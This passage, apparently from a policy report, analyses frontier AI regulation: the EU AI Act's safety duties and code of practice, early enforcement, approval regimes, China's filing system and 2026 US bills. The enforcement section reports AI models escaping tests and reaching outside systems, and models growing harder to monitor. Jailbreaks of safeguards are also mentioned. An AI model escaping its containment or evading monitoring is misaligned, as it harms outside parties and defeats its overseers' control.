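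Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores its request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's frontier law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The same EU maximum applies to a provider that refuses access to its model or sends the Commission misleading answers.

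### The code of practice

Article 55 is only a few lines long, and a developer can't tell from it which tests to run or when to stop. The EU published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

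A developer that follows the safety chapter starts by writing a framework, much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. For each danger, the framework defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It also estimates when the company will reach the next tier. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office can read the unredacted version.

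The developer must then assess four risks and look for others: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example whenever the computation used reaches a certain amount. Before release, it completes a full assessment that combines test results with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm could be.

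The developer may then proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, or add safeguards and assess it again. This is the closest European rules come to refusing a release, but the company makes the decision using its own thresholds, as it does under the Seoul commitments. Under the European rules, however, officials can read the company's reasoning and ask about it, backed by the power to impose a fine.

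The code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model before release. A developer can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act itself. Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires an evaluation but doesn't specify who performs it. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own testers are enough.

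All of this goes into a model report, in which the developer describes the model, explains why it judged the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, and lists the conditions under which its judgement of the risks would no longer hold. The developer attaches the evaluation results and any reports by outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Customers may therefore have the model for up to three weeks before officials have the full test results. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months.

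The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline would have required a first report on the Hugging Face break-in by 25 July 2026, ten days before California's deadline, if either set of rules covered the incident.

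### What a signature changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

Refusing to sign the code doesn't free Meta from its obligations under Article 55. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that hasn't signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said that companies that haven't signed can expect more questions. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

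A company that signs a code and follows every step could still, at least in principle, lose a case under Article 55. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and denies that they create a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require officials to treat a company that followed the code as compliant until someone proved otherwise. In practice, though, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for doing what its own code recommends.

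### One model through the calendar

Suppose a developer that has signed the code plans to release a new model on 1 September 2027, and works out on 1 February that training it will take more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer must do | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Nothing yet | Nothing, since it doesn't know about the model |
| 15 February | Notify the Commission by this date | Ask questions about a model that doesn't exist yet |
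| 15 March | Settle its framework, if it gave notice on the last day | Read the framework within five business days |
| March to August | Train, test and assess the model | Ask for information, if it knows what to ask for |
| 1 September | Release the model and send at least an interim report | Read why the developer thought the release acceptable |
| 22 September | Send the full report, if the AI Office accepted a delay | Study the results, evaluate the model, then request changes or a recall |

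In principle, this gives the EU more than six months' notice, better than any US law currently provides, but the notice is mostly about computation. The information that would justify stopping the model is in the report, and the developer doesn't have to volunteer it before launch day.

Officials could ask for test results in August under Article 91, but it is much less clear that they could use them to block the launch. Withdrawal and recall apply only to models already on the market. The power to "restrict the making available" of a model could be read as covering a launch that hasn't happened yet, but nobody has tried this. The AI Office would also have to consult the board before evaluating the model, and it would usually discuss the problem with the company before requesting anything. Officials can therefore normally stop a model only after its release. A company might still postpone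 a launch voluntarily if officials had asked a worrying question the week before.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027, so a model's release date can matter as much as its capabilities.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Over the summer, the AI Office opened some new sources of information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers and contractors can report a provider anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its provider. The general complaints form for the public does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

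The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, which is probably right, since his firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little misleading. Under the rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The rules for models make no such distinction, and a provider that doesn't reply risks a fine.

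Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. On this account, most of those 30 or so letters were about copyright and transparency, though the press often quotes the figure as if it measured scrutiny of dangerous models.

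By September the Commission had a harder problem. OpenAI had already had an incident in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels admitted OpenAI had never submitted the incident report that the AI Act required. Anthropic had disclosed that its models got into three outside organisations during tests, and on 18 September Google reported something similar about Gemini.

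The Commission sharpened its language on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had voluntarily handed over were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

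On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies sent incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

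The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had not publicly announced a fine, an order to change a model, or a recall.

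### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

A case against either company would have to overcome Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during evaluation.

The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes a warning from four members of the European Parliament that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and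 places it on the market, which supports his view.

The Commission has given two slightly different answers. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risk lasts from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Regnier gave a narrower answer, saying that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. That condition presumably comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and it would explain why the AI Office keeps asking which incidents affected Europe.

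The text gives the Commission a decent argument that the rules apply before release. Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can fall due before training begins, which would be strange if the rules applied only from release. The argument is strongest for a new version of a model already on sale, or one the company later releases, and weakest for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research, in which case the company's conduct would be at issue more than the particular model.

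Even if the Commission wins that argument, a recall would do little about an accident in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and is now using a different one. He suggested that regulators specify other measures they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

### What the 2026 amendments left alone

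The amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the duties on frontier models and their dates stayed the same. The consolidated text of Article 93 shows no amendment either.

One change removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which would have made the code valid throughout the Union. The Commission now only assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes its conclusion. The code therefore stays voluntary, and the Commission has one less way to give it more legal force.

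The amendments also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, seal records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The rules for the underlying models do not include powers this strong. Officials may use what they learn in an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these seem to include a case about the model. Most of the relevant staff and computers are in the United States, where EU officials cannot carry out inspections.

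### Slow, trusting and short of staff

The AI Office is easiest to criticise for its pace. It took three months to get from its first general questions to its second set of answers about the incidents, and in that time OpenAI and Anthropic released several new models. Virkkunen replies that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. Regulators do build cases that survive in court this way, but the process is poorly suited to a model that is dangerous on the day of its release. Nothing in the record so far suggests that the office could move much faster in an emergency.

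A second complaint, made in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, is that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. The Commission partly agrees. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work. Until those facilities are ready, officials would struggle to detect false information in a report unless the report contradicts itself.

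They would also need more people. The New Indian Express puts the AI Office's staff at about 125, and they can't all work on frontier models, since the office also promotes AI innovation and now supervises chatbots. Benifei and Pandit both say it needs more technical experts. The amending law promises the office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no money. Regnier maintains that the rules are "fully fit for purpose", but most of these critics object to how little capacity there is to use them.

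Companies complain instead that European rules delay products. The safety duties alone can't explain a long delay, because a developer needs no approval before launch and can deliver part of its report afterward. But the assessment takes work, and a cautious lawyer might advise waiting until the report's wording is legally safe. Virkkunen argues that the Act helps innovators by giving them legal certainty, which is hard to reconcile with the argument over Article 2. American restrictions can also delay access. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that, in a prominent case this year, Washington restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test the model. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

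The US government also affects how willing the Commission is to use its powers. President Trump regularly accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and the first two formal cases under these rules would both be against American companies. Benifei has asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing and operational independence. The office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the US over trade, so its independence depends on its superiors choosing not to interfere.

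## Requiring government approval before release

Under an approval regime, officials decide whether a model can be released, whereas the European Commission can normally act against a model only once customers have it. Makers of drugs and aircraft already need such approval, and China applies a version of this rule to chatbots. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several schemes for stopping dangerous releases. Only some involve approval in this strict sense, and none had become law by early December.

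### The argument from 2023

The standard argument for approval comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 listed authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The argument starts from three problems.

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computation and data, but a specific skill, such as unscrambling words, can improve suddenly from one model to the next (researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are). Users also find abilities that the developer missed. After companies released their early language models, people discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

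Developers can't guarantee that their safeguards will work either. People keep finding new jailbreaks, and the harm often depends on facts that nobody can know when the model is trained, such as whether someone will use its persuasive writing for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Finally, models spread, and many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one, because training one is very expensive but running it is cheap. In February 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. The next month, a Stanford team used LLaMA to make a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

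If all three claims are true, a fine after the event comes too late. By the time someone notices the dangerous ability, criminals or hostile governments may have the model, and a regulator can't fine them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a licence for wide release. To get one, a developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards, and it would lose the licence if it stopped meeting them. They also consider requiring a licence to develop frontier models, since someone could steal a model before release or the company could use it internally. American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens already apply at the development stage.

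They did not think the models of 2023 needed any of this. They thought licensing would be justified only if evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra have since made the evidence much stronger, at least for cyberattacks. People still disagree about whether other kinds of regulation would be enough.

### Uses or models

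Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody holds the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. Regulating applications also has the advantage that medicine, banking and aviation already have regulators who know those industries.

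Rules for particular sectors work well when the user is a hospital or a bank, but badly when the user is a criminal who has already decided to ignore the law against hacking. Anderljung and colleagues accept that such rules are valuable, but note that a general-purpose model reaches people whom nobody could have listed in advance. A motor also doesn't help its owner design a bomb, so the comparison with motors fails on the point that matters most here.

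Ng's side has a better argument in the paper's own evidence. If users keep discovering abilities that the developer missed, government testers will miss some of them too, and a model that passed its review in March may be dangerous by June. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. An approval can therefore never be final. A licence that officials can revise would solve part of the problem, as would a gradual release that begins with a small group of users, but neither helps once a developer has published the weights.

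### Who could afford a licence

When Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, many people suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluation teams, and they can wait out a review that would use up a start-up's money. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They suggest subsidizing smaller developers and keeping requirements as light as possible.

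The worry is less serious if the rule covers only the largest training runs. A company that has spent a billion dollars on research can pay for a review. Smaller firms would be affected indirectly, because many of them build products on other companies' models and would wait longer for new ones. A more plausible danger is that the threshold stays fixed as computing gets cheaper, until the rule covers firms that lawmakers never meant to include.

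### Whether the tests can support a refusal

A regulator who refuses a release has to give a reason that survives an appeal. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluations existed. Evaluation has improved since then but is still uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led mainly by Chinese researchers, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation.

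Whether an approval rule is workable depends largely on who has to prove what, because tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. A rule that lets officials refuse a model when they have found a serious danger is workable today for cyber capabilities, and perhaps for some biological ones. A rule that makes developers prove their models safe would be much harder to apply honestly, because no existing set of tests could provide the proof. Officials would have to refuse every model or approve some without adequate evidence that they are safe.

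Deciding whether to approve a release takes judgment even when the test results are clear. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a regulator with the power to refuse would have had to judge how long the model's tighter safeguards would hold, how much damage attackers could do after a jailbreak, and how much the model would help defenders in the meantime. Reasonable officials reading the same test report could disagree about all of these.

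### Favours and punishments

An administration could use its approval power to reward friendly companies and punish critics. It could approve a friendly company's model in a week but delay a critic's with repeated questions. This risk is plausible, since the US government had no published standard when it intervened against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The 2023 paper mostly considers a different abuse, in which the industry captures its regulator. Its suggestions include using independent experts, making former officials wait before they can work for companies they regulated, and rotating officials between posts. These measures would do little to restrain a president who wanted to punish a company. A written standard, a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a quick route to court would do more.

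Since June, the alternative to licensing in the United States has been informal pressure, which developers can't appeal, though opponents of licensing sometimes write as if it were a free market in models. A statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now, which may be part of the reason Anthropic wrote its own bill.

### China's filing system

China has run something close to an approval regime since its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

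For ordinary recommendation algorithms, "filing" is little more than sending a notice. For a chatbot, the provider submits its own assessment and supporting documents to the regulator's provincial office, which tests the service and passes the case to Beijing. The provider normally can't open the service to the public until it has a filing number. A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed this process needs only a lighter local registration.

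A technical document of February 2024, on which a national standard in force since November 2025 builds, sets out the tests:

| What the provider checks | Minimum requirement in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| Training data | At least 4,000 randomly chosen items read by people; 96% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | A list of at least 10,000 |
| The model's answers | A bank of at least 2,000 questions; 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers acceptable |
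| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it refuses 95% or more |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it refuses 5% or fewer |

The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image. The rest are mostly about discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of rights such as privacy. Some of the questions a model should answer are about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

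The Measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision, so a provider has to wait until it hears back. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. By contrast, Baidu and several other firms had opened their chatbots to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect.

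The regulator had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, and Chinese developers stayed within months of the American frontier throughout. A state can therefore review many AI services without ruining its industry. This record is much weaker evidence that a state can screen for catastrophic abilities. A pass mark of 90% may be tolerable for offensive text, but a model that gave usable instructions for a nerve agent one time in ten would be a disaster. The introduction to the 2024 document advises providers to pay attention to malware, biological weapons and self-replicating AI, but none of these is among the 31 risks that the question bank has to cover.

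The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train a model and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing. The filing requirement applies to public services, so it doesn't clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights.

Some Chinese experts want more than this. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a model down. This review would be quite unlike the one under the filing system, but the report doesn't represent government policy.

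### Five American proposals

The American proposals of 2026 differ most in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | If the state is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), under Commerce Department rules | Abilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 30 days, with one extension of 30 | The developer may release |
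| Senate draft, September | Unsettled; the company could go to federal court | Model "unsafe" | None announced | Unsettled |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed private auditors assess; courts can issue injunctions | Compliance with the Act, including adequate reduction of catastrophic risk | No waiting period | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Secretary of Commerce, with review by a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | No waiting period; orders last 45 or 90 days | Release goes ahead |
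| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | No waiting period | Release goes ahead |

Only the American AI Security Act clearly creates an approval regime. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

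The bill would require the kind of review that the June order left voluntary. In his *Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Gottheimer accepted that responsible companies would cooperate anyway, as Anthropic had with Mythos, but said this would not always be the norm. He also presents the bill as a way to compete with China safely. He said in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

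The deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers, which is the weakness of the Chinese system. It would also let models through if the agency were short of staff. An agency determined to stop a model could still recommend a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, such as one that resists every jailbreak. To prevent that, the bill will need a way to challenge unreasonable recommendations. The bill's review also leaves out loss of control, which both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft cover.

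Senators John Thune (the Republican leader), Ted Cruz (the commerce committee's chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests, and they had published no text.

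### Auditors and emergency orders

The other proposals let a release go ahead unless someone warns of a danger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. A section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes reports due before or at a new model's release, audits by government-licensed private organisations, and fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also authorises $100 million a year for the American testing centre, ten times its current funding.

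Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

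The Secretary would mostly depend on the auditors for warning. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require an auditor to report at least every six months, regardless of the developer's release schedule. If a company received its report in January and launched a new model in March, the next report might not arrive until July. The auditor would have to send a supplementary report within seven days if it concluded that a new ability had made its earlier judgement wrong, and tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. These requirements could stop a model before release, provided the auditor already had access to it and looked for the relevant risk.

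The company would hire its own auditor. An auditor that wrongly passed a dangerous model would be immune from lawsuits over the resulting catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The bill's sponsors presumably feared that nobody would take the job without this immunity, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main reason for auditors to be careful. Auditors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, an odd judgement to leave to a private firm that the developer pays.

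These audits apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Even the tier below requires $50 million in revenue, so most of the duties would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* warns that a single new office would have to license auditors, write the main rules, review incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

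Anthropic's draft makes it hardest for the government to block a release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The firm adds that no incident disclosed so far has caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths. That record doesn't settle much, since the standard concerns future harm, but a judge would have to predict harm well beyond what the evidence so far shows.

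If Anthropic's draft had applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, the government could have shown the judge AISI's results. It would also have had to argue that someone would soon get past OpenAI's safeguards and attack targets worth a billion dollars. OpenAI would have replied that the simulated network had no security staff, and a cautious judge might well have let the release proceed. The draft protects well against a vindictive government, but a well-meaning one would probably lose many of the cases it ought to win.

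### What a review costs in time

Epoch AI found in 2026 that leading models had kept first place for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of that period, and a 60-day review would outlast it.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would lead for 49 days before a rival overtakes it. If only that developer has to wait, a 30-day review cuts its lead to 19 days, and a 60-day review means it launches 11 days after the rival. But if the rival's model also has to wait 60 days, both launches move by the same amount and the first developer keeps its 49-day lead. The seven-week figure is therefore a strong argument against a review that covers only some competitors, but a much weaker one against a review that covers them all.

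An American law would not cover every competitor. A 60-day delay would cut the American lead over the best Chinese systems by between a quarter and two-thirds, depending on which estimate of that lead is right. This would weaken American developers' position in foreign markets, and at home too if customers could download the Chinese model.

The delay would also be shorter than the review if the developer had already planned to spend some of that time on its own tests. But the review and the developer's tests can't overlap completely, because testers prefer to work on the final version. Having to review each new version would be a more lasting problem. If a company released four substantially modified models a year and each needed a 60-day review, it would have a model under review for 240 days of the year.

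The government's workload looks manageable by comparison. Under the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning considered, 14 to 16 new models a year would need review. If each review took 30 days, a little over one model would be under review at a time on average, or about two and a half if each took 60 days. The review team would need enough staff to test two or three models at once, and it would need to prepare most of its tests beforehand.

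Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often a review prevents harm. In the simplest terms, a review pays for itself when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the review prevents a disaster, H is the damage the disaster would have done, and C is the cost of the delay and the testing. Suppose a delay costs the public and the company $100 million between them. A review that might prevent $1 billion in damage, the figure in several of the bills, would have to succeed one time in ten. If the possible damage were $100 billion, one time in a thousand would be enough. The figures are invented, but they show where people really disagree. Someone who expects at worst a string of expensive hacks will find a two-month review wasteful, and someone who takes an engineered pandemic seriously will hardly notice its cost.

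The calculation also leaves out the effects of the delay itself. The developer's staff can keep using the model during the review, perhaps to build its successor, so a longer review widens the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about. A rule that treated early access for defenders, such as Anthropic's programme for Mythos 5, as a release would delay both the risk and repairs to vulnerable software. A sensible statute would let officials approve defensive partners early.

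### State laws and the new Congress

Companies want a federal law partly because it might replace state laws. Congress has resisted overriding them before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The draft Great American AI Act would override, for three years, any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the affected laws to include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill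 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Although the clause covers "new" obligations, the Office of Rep. Trahan names the same three existing state laws as its target. A state rule requiring approval before release doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas, so a state might still try to impose one. The earlier draft would almost certainly have prevented that.

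The midterm elections of 3 November weakened the case for a deal in which companies accept federal rules and states give up their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The stricter state laws, which are the ones companies want to escape, would then stay in force, so companies would gain very little uniformity.

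Some members of Congress want to go much further than any proposal in the table. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. On 4 December, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether to override state laws and that President Trump had resisted anything that might slow the industry.

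An approval law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes there. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The bills introduced in 2026 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

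## Stopping or withdrawing a model

The Commerce Department had already withdrawn two models that Anthropic's customers were using while Congress was still debating whether officials should be able to block a dangerous model. It did so without a new law, using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. American and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). No law required that approval, and it did not protect Anthropic three days later.

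*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

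On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline everywhere. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. Herrera and Nolan place the 90 minutes before the letter, which fits better because the shutdown took more than four hours.

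Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get the models, but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

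The restriction was an odd response to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans, including any criminals among them, would have kept access to both models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who still advised the president on technology, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos's cyber capabilities, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as writing, "Dario refused." Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that he called the export control a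 reluctant step and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

Sacks also asked how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call a jailbreak of it minor. The question was fair, because Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards.

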